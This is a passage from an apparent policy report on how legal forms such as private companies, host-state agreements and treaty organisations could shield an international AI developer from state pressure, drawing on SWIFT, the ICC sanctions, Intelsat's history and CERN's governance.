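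Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006, and European privacy authorities objected. SWIFT built a new data centre in Switzerland, and from 2010 it no longer stored intra-European messages in the United States. But a treaty between the EU and the United States restored American access in August 2010. It lets the US Treasury request the data from SWIFT in Europe, after the EU police agency Europol has checked each request. Moving the data therefore gave Europe some control over the process.

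The location of the data did not protect the Iranian banks under EU sanctions, which SWIFT disconnected in March 2012. EU law required this, though a US Senate committee had also just approved a bill that threatened messaging services like SWIFT. After a nuclear deal with Iran, SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016.

In 2018 Europe took the opposite position. After President Trump left the nuclear deal and reimposed American sanctions, the EU extended its "blocking statute" to cover them. This 1996 law forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. In early November the US Treasury Secretary warned that SWIFT itself could face sanctions if it served the banks on the American list. A few days later SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks, calling this a regrettable step to protect the stability of the financial system.

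The United States could not order SWIFT to do anything in 2018, but it could threaten the company because SWIFT's owners all needed dollars. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate channel for trade with Iran, INSTEX, in January 2019. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. An AI developer with foreign banks and investors could easily end up in SWIFT's position.

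### What a treaty adds

RISC-V, Libra and SWIFT were private bodies, so they were subject to the ordinary law of the countries where they operated. When states create an organisation by treaty, they usually give it rights that no private company has. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations has been the model for many later treaties.

The first right is legal personality, which lets the organisation own property, sign contracts and make agreements with states in its own name. Because it isn't a company of any country, no government can change its statutes by amending company law or give it orders as its home state.

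Under the agreements that CERN and ITER have with their host states, the organisation's premises and archives are inviolable, so the host's officials may not enter or search them without permission. This protection would be valuable to an AI developer because a treaty could define its archives to include the model weights and user records. The host could not then lawfully send officials to copy the weights, though it could do so with an ordinary company.

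Immunity means that nobody can sue the organisation or seize its property unless it agrees, and officials have similar protection for what they do in their work. The organisation pays no direct taxes. Its staff and the representatives of its members have a right to enter the host state, so the host has to give them visas.

The 1946 convention also exempts the United Nations from "prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports" of goods it needs for official use. The same clause in an AI developer's treaty could cover chips, but it would help only if the countries that export chips had joined the treaty. No government has yet had to apply such a clause to a purchase of several million processors, and a supplier state might well insist on an exception for national security.

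Host-state agreements often cover utilities too. In its 1947 agreement with the United Nations, the United States promised to use its powers to keep the New York headquarters supplied with electricity, water and other services. A frontier developer might need several gigawatts, compared with a few megawatts for an office building, and a host facing power cuts at home could find such a promise hard to keep.

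An organisation can sometimes get legal immunity without a treaty among governments. The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law, but since 1993 an agreement with Switzerland has given it immunity and inviolable premises. A privately financed AI developer could ask for something similar, but Switzerland gave the Red Cross this status because of its humanitarian work and might hesitate to give it to a company that sells software.

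### Immunity has limits in other countries' courts

An international organisation that does business abroad may be sued there. In the leading case, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, had lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power station in the Indian state of Gujarat. Local farmers and fishermen, including Budha Ismail Jam, sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They argued that the plant had damaged their water, air and fishing grounds and that the IFC had not enforced its own environmental conditions.

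An American law of 1945 gives international organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete then, but since 1976 American law has let people sue foreign governments over commercial activities. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that international organisations have the immunity that foreign governments have now. Justice Breyer dissented, fearing that lawsuits would interfere with organisations that do their public work by commercial means.

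The villagers still lost because the lower courts found that their case was essentially about conduct in India, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it again in 2022. But a developer that sold access to a model in the United States would be much more clearly engaged in commerce there, so it could face the same lawsuits over copyright or harm to users as any other company.

The Supreme Court pointed out that an organisation's founding treaty can set a higher level of immunity, which helps if the United States is a party. Otherwise the organisation depends on the 1945 law, which normally covers only bodies in which the United States takes part, and the president can reduce or withdraw that immunity by executive order. Some European courts also consider whether victims have another way to seek a remedy. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the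 immunity of the European Space Agency partly because its contract workers had other ways to pursue their claims. An AI developer would therefore have a stronger claim to immunity in such courts if it set up its own tribunal for complaints.

### When the host state breaks its promises

The United States, which hosts the United Nations, has tested a host-state agreement more publicly than any other state. The 1947 agreement forbids American authorities to obstruct people travelling to the headquarters on UN business, whatever the relations between their governments and the United States. The United States argues that it kept the right to refuse people entry on security grounds through a reservation Congress attached when approving the agreement. The United Nations disputes this.

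In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva the next month so that he could speak. In 2014 the Obama administration refused a visa to Hamid Aboutalebi, whom Iran had chosen as its ambassador to the UN, because of his link to the group that seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. In August 2025 the State Department denied or revoked the visas of Palestinian officials before the Assembly's annual meeting in New York, and the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, spoke by video link.

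The agreement has worked better in court. In 1987 Congress passed a law ordering the closure of the PLO's observer mission to the UN. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the United States had to accept arbitration, which the government had refused. In June 1988, a federal judge in New York ruled that the law did not override the agreement because Congress had not clearly said it should. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

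A host can break its promises to admit individual visitors without closing the organisation, and the United Nations has no quick remedy when it does. An AI developer would be at greater risk from visa refusals for staff than for visiting dignitaries. Engineers can work from elsewhere for a while, but a host that kept refusing visas to one member's nationals could slowly push that member out of the project.

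### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague is the best current test of whether a treaty protects an organisation against a powerful state that has not joined it. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The United States, China, Russia and India are not among its 125 member states. Its treaty gives it legal personality and immunity, and it has a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands.

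The International Criminal Court's treaty lets it try people from non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States objects that it never consented. The court answers that so large a group of states could create a body whose existence other states must recognise, as the international lawyer Marc Weller explains in *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The United Nations made a similar claim in 1949, and the International Court of Justice accepted it. Weller finds the comparison "somewhat daring", though he thinks the court has other good arguments. A dozen middle powers that founded an AI developer would have a weaker claim. Even if the United States recognised the developer as a legal person, it would have no duty to let American companies sell to it.

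On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order authorising sanctions on people connected with the International Criminal Court. The order responded to arrest warrants against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister (JURIST, *US State Department imposes sanctions on four ICC officials*, 2025). The first target was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By August 2026 the list had grown to nine of the 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and one other official (Corder, *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*, 2026). The latest additions included the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan.

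These officials live in Europe, and most come from countries allied with or friendly to the United States. The sanctions affected them anyway because private firms complied. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Publishes Regulations to Implement the Executive Order Imposing Sanctions* explains that a company outside the United States can be liable if it causes an American firm to break the sanctions, for example by sending a payment through a bank in New York. The company can also be sanctioned itself if it gives a listed person "material support". Many firms do more than the law requires to avoid any risk. Justice Info's *Life under sanctions* describes officials who face new obstacles every week, and insurers who may cancel a policy overnight.

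#### The prosecutor's email

The best-known example is disputed. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

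In both versions, Khan lost his Microsoft account because of the sanctions, and the rest of the court kept theirs. The versions differ on how far Microsoft was responsible. The court may have disconnected Khan itself to protect everyone else's service, which would fit Microsoft's careful wording. Either way, the Dutch government had no part in the decision, and the court's immunity did not affect it.

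The court then started to replace its American suppliers. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court would move from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, developed by a company the German government owns. Three court employees told Quell (2026), in *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*, that the court had left Microsoft for a German provider by September 2026. It had also switched to insurers and financial providers without business in the United States. These changes took more than a year, though the court mainly needed email, documents and payments. An AI developer could copy these precautions, but it could not buy a European replacement for Nvidia's chips.

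#### Sanctions on the whole court

On 9 October 2026 the United States put sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC". The measures freeze the court's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to provide it with money, goods or services. They take full effect on 7 April 2027, after a 180-day delay for talks (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions*).

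ABN Amro, the Dutch bank that handles the International Criminal Court's money, is exposed to American pressure even though its largest shareholder is the Dutch state, which also hosts the court. The bank's division that settles share trades has a large American business and made a profit of €298 million in 2025. Washington could fine the bank, prosecute it or put it on the sanctions list. Cedric Ryngaert, a law professor at Utrecht, told the Dutch broadcaster RTL that the rules are so unclear that companies cannot tell whether they are covered, which frightens them off. In November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the search for a way to keep the court's payments flowing "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026).

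Lawyers and campaign groups want the European Commission to use the blocking statute to forbid European firms from obeying the American sanctions. ABN Amro might then have to break either EU or US law. Quell adds that it is unclear whether the statute can protect the court, since the court is an international body, not a European one. Given SWIFT's decision in 2018, a bank probably would not choose to follow EU law over US law.

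The sanctions may be milder in practice. Sputnik's *Media: the International Criminal Court can continue to work with US IT companies despite sanctions* (2026, in Chinese) relays a Dutch newspaper's report that, on the day of the announcement, the US Treasury issued a licence with no end date for American technology companies to keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Russia has its own dispute with the court, so the report needs better confirmation. If the report is correct, the court's software depends on an American permission that the Treasury could presumably withdraw.

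The Netherlands, as host state, has defended the International Criminal Court from direct attack. In October the Dutch government rejected a Russian request to extradite nine court officials (reported alongside The Hague Insider's *US sanctions against ICC to take effect in six months*, 2026). Two sources told Quell that American officials had encouraged the Netherlands to leave the court, which it has not done. Chad has announced its withdrawal, citing American concerns that an official raised in a telephone call in July. Venezuela has also announced that it will leave.

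Some members of the International Criminal Court may be willing to change what it does. In public they have played down the sanctions, but several diplomats said privately that the court could clarify its power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). On 7 December the members unanimously approved terms for talks with Washington (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). An AI developer's members might face a similar choice, perhaps between losing their bank and letting Washington test each model before release.

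Three of the court's judges are also suing in American courts to overturn the sanctions against them, MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) describes another case, which the group filed with three other organisations in August. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine ruled on free speech grounds that the government could not punish two American human rights advocates for working with the prosecutor. So far the success has come from Americans' constitutional rights, which do little for a foreign organisation.

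The court is still operating 22 months after the first order, and it has had time to prepare. The more serious test will come in April 2027. An AI developer might anger Washington less, since it would not claim the power to put American soldiers on trial. But it would be more vulnerable, because it would need a constant supply of chips as well as a bank.

### Which positions does each legal form protect against?

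The table applies the cases above to the four positions from which a state can act against a developer.

| Legal form | Host state | Supplier state | Dominant member | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company in a neutral country, like SWIFT | Only the protection that local courts give any company | None | Depends on who owns it | Frees the company from its old home, but not its foreign staff, owners or investors |
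| Private body with a host-state agreement, like the Red Cross | Strong against searches, seizures and lawsuits, as long as the host keeps its word | None | Depends on who funds it | Same as above |
| Treaty organisation without the supplier state, like the ICC | Strong, and other members can hold the host to its promises | None | Depends on the voting rules and the budget | The organisation has no home country, but non-members can still act against staff and suppliers |
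| Treaty organisation with the supplier state as a member | Strong | Some, if the treaty exempts its purchases from export controls | Weak if the supplier state has a large share of votes or money | Members can grant staff immunity and promise not to restrict them |

A neutral seat therefore mainly protects against a home country, while a treaty mainly protects against a host. The Geneva developer with chips in Norway would need an agreement that covers both Switzerland and Norway, because immunity in Geneva would not stop the Norwegian authorities from closing the data centre.

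Only a treaty that includes the supplier state offers any legal protection for the supply of chips. For now the main supplier is the United States, which could still leave the treaty or claim a security exception. It would also expect a large say in return for its money and technology, and its partners would have to decide how many votes to give it.

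## Who controlled Intelsat, and for how long?

When Intelsat was founded in 1964, the United States supplied nearly all the technology and most of the money, and it took a matching share of the votes. Its control lasted about fifteen years and faded as other countries learned to build satellites and rockets.

### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all American international telephone calls, told the US regulator that it wanted to build a satellite system. Its satellites would have flown at medium altitude and moved across the sky, so every country using them would have needed expensive ground stations to track them. According to Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), officials disliked the plan because Washington wanted to win over poorer countries in its contest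 with the Soviet Union. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve those countries, since most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe.

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system, and he committed the country to both in May. Government departments then disagreed about who should own the satellite system. The Defense Department wanted private ownership, which it expected to be quicker. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments, and the Justice Department feared a monopoly.

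The US *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* settled the matter with a compromise, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with a legal duty to build the system in cooperation with other countries. Telephone companies got half of its shares and the general public the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the president appointed three more directors. Comsat's share sale in June 1964 raised $200 million, and investors wanted more shares than were on offer.

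Congress made this commitment before the government had discussed it with any other country. Kenny Grosselin argues in the Space Force Journal that it reflected a deliberate strategy, and that three administrations put international cooperation ahead of short-term profit.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The interim agreements signed in August 1964 favoured the United States. In return, the Europeans got a promise to negotiate a permanent treaty a few years later, by which time everybody expected the American lead to have shrunk.

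### Capital, charges and contracts

Each government signed the main agreement, then either signed a second one itself or named a telecommunications body to do so. Whoever signed the second agreement paid the country's share of the costs and held its stake. The Postmaster General signed for Britain and Comsat for the United States. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) estimates the cost of the system at $200 million. Comsat owed 61% of that, or $122 million, and Britain, the second-largest investor, owed $16.8 million.

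Members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they had paid. They also paid for each unit of satellite capacity they used. These charges covered running costs, repaid members' capital over time and gave them a return in proportion to their shares. A member that fell three months behind with its capital payments lost its rights.

The first shares were based on forecasts of telephone traffic. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), tied them to actual use. A country that accounted for 5% of the use paid 5% of the charges, put up 5% of the capital and received 5% of the return. It would gain little by arguing for lower charges or higher returns, because any change in its charges would be offset by a change in its return. The treaty also required the same rate for everyone buying the same type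 of service.

The 1964 agreement called for contracts to go to whoever offered the best equipment at the best price, and for work to be spread among members according to their shares only when bids were comparable. American firms therefore won almost everything at first. CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) puts the non-American share of the contracts at zero for the first generation of satellites, 3% for the second, 6% for the third and between 28% and 37% for the fourth. Members could use inventions from this work free of charge, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the rule excluded anything to do with rockets.

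### Counting the votes

The Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed Intelsat, and each member's votes equalled its percentage share. Hadshar and MacAskill give the American share as 60.1%, but the annex to the 1964 agreement lists 61.0%, and the nineteen shares there total exactly 100.

The difference matters because later members could take up to 17% in total, which reduced every founder's share in proportion. If they took the full 17%, the United States would keep 83% of its original share. An original share of 61.0% could therefore never fall below 50.6%, but one of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, just short of a majority.

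| Members | Votes in 1964 | Votes if later members took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Britain, France and West Germany | 20.6 | 17.1 |
| Other European founders | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Later members | 0 | 17.0 |

Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could make them alone. Decisions on fourteen listed matters, including budgets, charges, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. At the start that meant 73.5 votes. The other members had 39 votes in total, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States.

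The United States also needed allies, but not many. With the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, it was still four votes short. Britain alone could supply those, as could Italy and Switzerland together. Blocking the Americans took more than 26.5 votes. The Europeans had 30.5 between them, so their veto failed if any one of Britain, France or West Germany sided with the United States.

Even a united Europe could only delay the decisions needed to reach global coverage. If the committee went 60 days without agreeing on the type of satellite, a budget item, a contract or a launch, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan held together.

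New members weakened the European position further. With later members at their full 17%, the Europeans would have held about 25 votes and needed almost 37 to block a decision. The United States could have got all 12.5 extra votes it needed from the newcomers. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Members may have really agreed, or those who expected to lose may have seen no point in forcing a vote.

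### Comsat as manager, and the only rockets

Comsat was also Intelsat's manager. It drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, chose the contractors, signed the contracts in its own name and operated the satellites. The committee set general policy and had to approve contracts above $500,000, but it depended on Comsat for most of its information. Comsat was an American company, subject to American law. It had ordered Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, before the interim agreements existed.

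The United States had leverage over members that wanted their own satellites, because it was the only country outside the Soviet Union with rockets that could put a communications satellite into the right orbit. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a policy of refusing help with foreign communications satellites unless they fitted in with Intelsat. A 1967 revision, excerpted in the White House's *NSAM 338* (1965), softened the tone but kept the aim of a single global system and stated that the United States "may decline to make available space technology".

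France and West Germany soon came up against this policy. In June 1967 they agreed to build two satellites called Symphonie. According to the CIA memorandum, they wanted to improve Europe's position in aerospace, win more Intelsat contracts and avoid a minor role in the global system. France also hoped to connect French-speaking Africa. The two governments split the work equally between their industries, which caused delays whenever the shares became unequal. By 1970 the expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch had moved from 1969 to 1973.

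The satellites also needed a rocket. In 1968 NASA, the American space agency, offered to launch them for a fee if both sides agreed that the project was experimental. France and West Germany preferred to wait for Europa II, a rocket that several European countries were developing together.

Meanwhile, Europe was discussing whether to give up its own rockets and join the American space shuttle programme. Rogers (1971), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, reported that the Europeans would do so only if the United States promised to launch their regional satellites. American negotiators tied any promise to Intelsat's opinion of the satellite. In October 1970 they seemed ready to launch one unless two-thirds of the members objected, but four months later they wanted two-thirds in favour. The change would have let a little over a third of the members block a launch,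 when the same number could have secured one under the earlier version.

Europa II exploded on its only flight, in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in the spring of 1973. Symphonie then had to use American rockets and accept American terms. The three governments exchanged notes on the launches in June 1974 (State Department, *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*, 1974). The satellites were launched from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* explains that the contract limited them to experimental and humanitarian uses, which ended the hope of competing with Intelsat.

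By then Europe had decided to build another rocket, later named Ariane, which ministers from ten countries approved on 31 July 1973. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* traces the programme to the American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". ArianeGroup builds the rocket, so it has an interest in that account. France had wanted its own launcher for years, partly for general independence, and the ministers voted almost a year before the notes. Still, the American condition had been known since 1968, and it gave France its best argument for funding the rocket.

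Ariane first flew in December 1979. Intelsat had already ordered a launch, and the engineer who proposed Arianespace, the company that sells Ariane launches, recalls in Via Satellite (2026) that this order made his plan more credible. According to Arianespace's press kit for a 2007 launch, Ariane rockets had carried 38 Intelsat satellites since 1983. The United States had used its launch monopoly to protect Intelsat from competitors. That monopoly was gone within fifteen years, but ending it took several governments, a failed rocket and more than a decade. A country refused AI chips would have to wait at least as long for an alternative.

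### How the United States lost control

The permanent treaty took more than two years to negotiate and came into force in February 1973. It reduced American power in three ways. Comsat had to hand over management to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. An Assembly of Parties, in which every state had one vote, took over general policy. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes on the new Board of Governors, which ran the business.

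Under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), any part of a governor's voting share above 40% is divided equally among the other governors. If the United States had accounted for half the use, its extra ten points would have been split among about twenty other governors, giving each roughly half a point. That would have mattered much more to a group of small countries with 2% than to Britain.

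On important questions the board needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the agreement of all but three governors, regardless of their voting shares. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route, but it needed three other governors to block the second. The second route therefore ended its veto, which a 40% cap alone would not have done.

The United States had also wanted the treaty to rule out regional satellite systems, but members could now build them if they were technically compatible with Intelsat and did it no "significant economic harm". The Assembly gave only a non-binding recommendation on each proposal. Eutelsat, a European system, began operating in the early 1980s, and Indonesia and the Arab states acquired satellites too.

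In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. The first fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic followed in 1988, and cables gradually took over ordinary telephone calls between rich countries. Intelsat had to cut its prices on those routes, and the equal-rates rule meant it also had to cut them in poorer countries, where it faced little competition. Hadshar and MacAskill think this is largely why developed countries stopped supporting the organisation. The United States also had less need to win friends with satellites after the Cold War, and by the late 1990s it accounted for only about a fifth of Intelsat's use.

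### Privatisation, debt and American licences

The United States influenced how Intelsat ended despite having only a small vote. In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, to restrict Intelsat's access to parts of the US market unless it privatised by the spring of 2001 on terms set by Congress. Intelsat had already moved five satellites into a separate Dutch company in 1998. Its members approved full privatisation in November 2000, and in July 2001 the satellites passed to a new company in Bermuda. Many members wanted to privatise anyway, so the Act probably affected the timing and terms more than the outcome.

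A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to ensure that the company kept serving every region without discrimination and protected countries that depended on it. The company committed to this in a public services agreement. But ITSO owned no satellites and could not license any.

Satellites need positions in orbit and radio frequencies, and only states can register these internationally. Intelsat's members called the positions and frequencies they had built up their Common Heritage. When Intelsat was privatised, they chose the United States as the main state to hold the registrations, with the FCC licensing the satellites. American regulators did take the members' interests into account in 2008, when the FCC changed the licences so that any successor to Intelsat would have to accept the public service obligations.

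ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (c)(ii)* (2018) shows how little the members could do about the rest. In March 2007 they approved a treaty amendment to protect the Common Heritage if the company gave up an orbital position, misused it or went bankrupt. Two-thirds of the member states had to ratify the amendment, which took until October 2016, and it came into force on 16 January 2017. Four days earlier, the United States had asked to cancel the registration of one of the positions, 177 degrees east. The company may have had no further use for it. But ITSO had already protested to the State Department about the loss of a neighbouring position in 2015, and it discovered the new request only through routine checks.

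The company's finances were a separate problem. Private equity firms bought Intelsat in 2005 and borrowed heavily. It took on more debt when it bought a competitor, PanAmSat, and when it was sold again in 2008. In May 2020, owing about $15 billion, it filed for bankruptcy in Virginia, partly because it needed cash to clear radio frequencies that the FCC wanted for mobile phones. It stood to receive almost $5 billion later for clearing them. The satellites kept working throughout. Intelsat left bankruptcy in 2022 with less than half the debt, and in July 2025 the Luxembourg company SES bought it for $3.1 billion. The state of Luxembourg and its public banks hold a third of the votes in SES.

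American sanctions also applied to the private company, and in October 2012 Intelsat reportedly stopped carrying Iran's state broadcaster because of them. The European operator Eutelsat dropped the broadcaster in the same month, so American pressure was not the only reason it lost satellite carriage. Iran's membership of ITSO, which existed to secure access without discrimination, did not keep the channels on Intelsat.

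### The single-state test in 1965, 1975 and after 2001

In 1965 Intelsat had one satellite, Early Bird, between North America and Europe. If the United States had withdrawn, Comsat could have stopped operating it that day. The Europeans owned 30.5% of the satellite but couldn't steer it, and they would have had nobody at the American end to take their calls. Cables would have carried some of the traffic. No other member could have built and launched a replacement, so Intelsat failed both halves of the test. It would easily have passed if any other single member had withdrawn, because the remaining members would have taken over that member's share.

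By 1975 Intelsat had satellites over three oceans with a design life of seven years. Comsat still ran them under contract from Washington, and American withdrawal would probably have interrupted service everywhere. The other members might have regained control from ground stations outside the United States after weeks or months, since Intelsat now legally owned the satellites and many countries had experienced engineers. This is a guess, because nobody ever had to try. The other members could not have launched new satellites for years, because Europa II had been cancelled and Ariane was four years from its first flight.

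Intelsat was most independent in the mid-1980s, when it had its own management, could buy European launches, and the United States held only about a quarter of the votes. Its headquarters and much of its equipment were still American, so a hostile US government could have seriously disrupted it, but probably could not have shut it down permanently. In the same period, the United States stopped protecting it from competitors.

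After 2001 Intelsat again failed to protect its service against the United States, which held the registrations, issued the licences and could impose sanctions on individual customers. The company could buy satellites and rockets in Europe, but it would have needed other licences, other orbital positions and lenders willing to back it in a dispute with Washington. Since the sale to SES, some cooperation from Luxembourg has also mattered.

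### Hadshar and MacAskill's case for Intelsat

Hadshar and MacAskill recommend early Intelsat as one model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. They leave open whether an international AGI project is a good idea.

Hadshar and MacAskill's main point is that Intelsat worked. It took two years from the 1962 Act to set up the organisation and another five to cover the globe. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for over a decade, while its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed tiny. The United States could have gone ahead alone but judged that it would gain more by sharing. Its allies got a say and access to technology that they could not have developed in time. Hadshar and MacAskill attribute the speed to a small group of negotiators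 and to the interim agreements, which put off the hardest questions. They also credit the project with changing the technology. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator rather than AT&T's moving ones. This suited countries that could afford only simple ground stations.

This is a fair account of the 1960s, but it measures success by what the United States and its allies each wanted from the project, which did not include protection against the United States. Intelsat failed the test in 1965 because of the weighted votes that Hadshar and MacAskill praise for giving Washington "primary control". Hadshar and MacAskill also cover only in outline the years after 1973, which matter most to a country that fears a cut-off.

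Hadshar and MacAskill concede four differences between satellites and AGI. One is that AGI's potential benefits are much larger. They put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and suggest that this could make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a great deal. Another is that AGI's military uses are more important, which would make the United States less willing to share. Intelsat had trouble getting technical information because of American arms export rules. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest keeping the membership small, or giving a few founders full access and later members less.

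Governments have much less experience with AI than they had with telecommunications, and private companies own almost all the chips. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, above all on TSMC and ASML. Hadshar and MacAskill expect this dependence to make an agreement more attractive to both sides but slower to negotiate, because allies with something to offer can hold out for better terms.

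The last difference helps the allies less than it appears to. A satellite call to France needed a French ground station, so the United States needed French consent before it could sell the service there. An American AI company can reach customers in France over the internet without a French partner. The United States has a reason to stay on good terms with its chip suppliers, but it doesn't need to offer them a share in a developer to sell them AI.

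Hadshar and MacAskill also see a problem with repeating the 1964 bargain. The United States agreed to renegotiate later partly because it expected its lead to shrink, so it was giving up influence it would probably have lost anyway. If it expects its lead in AI to grow, it has much less reason to make the same commitment.

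## Who can stop or steer CERN and ITER?

Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to the money they put in, which is how the United States came to control it. CERN gives every member state one vote regardless of how much it pays, and the United States has never been a member. ITER's seven members mostly vote according to their contributions, but any one of them can block the biggest decisions.

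### One vote each at CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN to share accelerators that could match the American ones. An accelerator speeds particles up to nearly the speed of light and collides them so physicists can study what comes out. The largest is CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012.

CERN's members govern it through a Council under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of those voting, and the budget needs two-thirds of those voting. Starting a new programme, choosing the Director-General and setting each country's share of the costs require two-thirds of all members. Admitting a new member or amending the Convention requires the agreement of every member.

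Each member's share of CERN's costs depends on its national income, averaged over three years. Contributions for 2026 total about 1.23 billion Swiss francs. According to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*, Germany pays 20.4%, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.2%. Choosing a Director-General takes a two-thirds majority, which is 17 of the 25 members. On paper, the 17 that pay least could choose one whom the other eight opposed, though together they provide less than 23% of the money.

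The largest contributors have some protection in the Finance Committee, which considers financial matters before the Council does. The cover sheet of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) gives the committee's voting rule for that document as a majority of the members voting that also provides at least 51% of all contributions. Germany, Britain and France provide 48.5%, so they could block a recommendation with one more country, even one as small as Slovakia. The Council doesn't apply the 51% rule, but the same governments sit on it and would probably not ignore the objection.

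Large contributors also have more influence than their votes give them. In 1996, when the Council was deciding how to build the LHC, Germany had one of nineteen votes. It demanded lower contributions because of the cost of reunification, and the Council cut every member's by more than 7%. CERN later borrowed money to finish the machine.

A CERN member can leave by giving notice, which takes effect at the end of the next calendar year, so the others have between 12 and 24 months to adjust. Spain left in 1969, and the laboratory carried on without it until it came back in 1983, though Spain was not one of the main contributors.

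### Two host states

CERN has its seat in Geneva, but most of the LHC ring lies under France. Its legal status agreements with Switzerland, from 1955, and France, from 1965, protect it against searches and lawsuits, as is usual for international organisations. Under the *Tripartite agreement* between CERN and its two host states, the French and Swiss authorities jointly supervise radiation protection and the safety of its installations.

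CERN needs both of its host states, Switzerland and France, so having two does not make it safer than having one. Either government could stop the LHC within a day, and the other could not restart it. The headquarters and many of the laboratories are in Switzerland. The accelerators' main control room is in France, as is the power line that normally supplies them, though there is a Swiss backup connection. During the 2022 energy crisis, CERN ended its year's run two weeks early to ease the load on the French grid.

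Neither France nor Switzerland, CERN's two host states, has tried to stop its work. Both gain jobs and contracts from the laboratory, and its work threatens nobody. For an AI developer, a second host state would protect access only if each site could run the service alone. If the service needed both sites, a second host would add another government that could shut it down.

### Open results and no customers

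The Convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN may not do military work and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. It has no commercial product. In 1993 it gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which its staff had invented.

Because CERN publishes its results, no state can take them back, just as no state could take back the RISC-V specification. CERN stores more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of data from the LHC experiments, and computing centres in dozens of countries hold copies and do much of the analysis. Each centre promises computing power every year, and CERN reports that in 2025 the experiments used all of it plus about 30% more that happened to be free. The work can be divided this way because thousands of physicists can analyse different collisions separately, whereas training one AI model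 needs chips that constantly exchange results.

CERN switched the LHC off for an upgrade at the end of June 2026, and it will probably not restart before 2030. The shutdown did not cut anyone off from a service. Physicists have years of data to study, and most can wait for more.

### Russia and the Dubna institute

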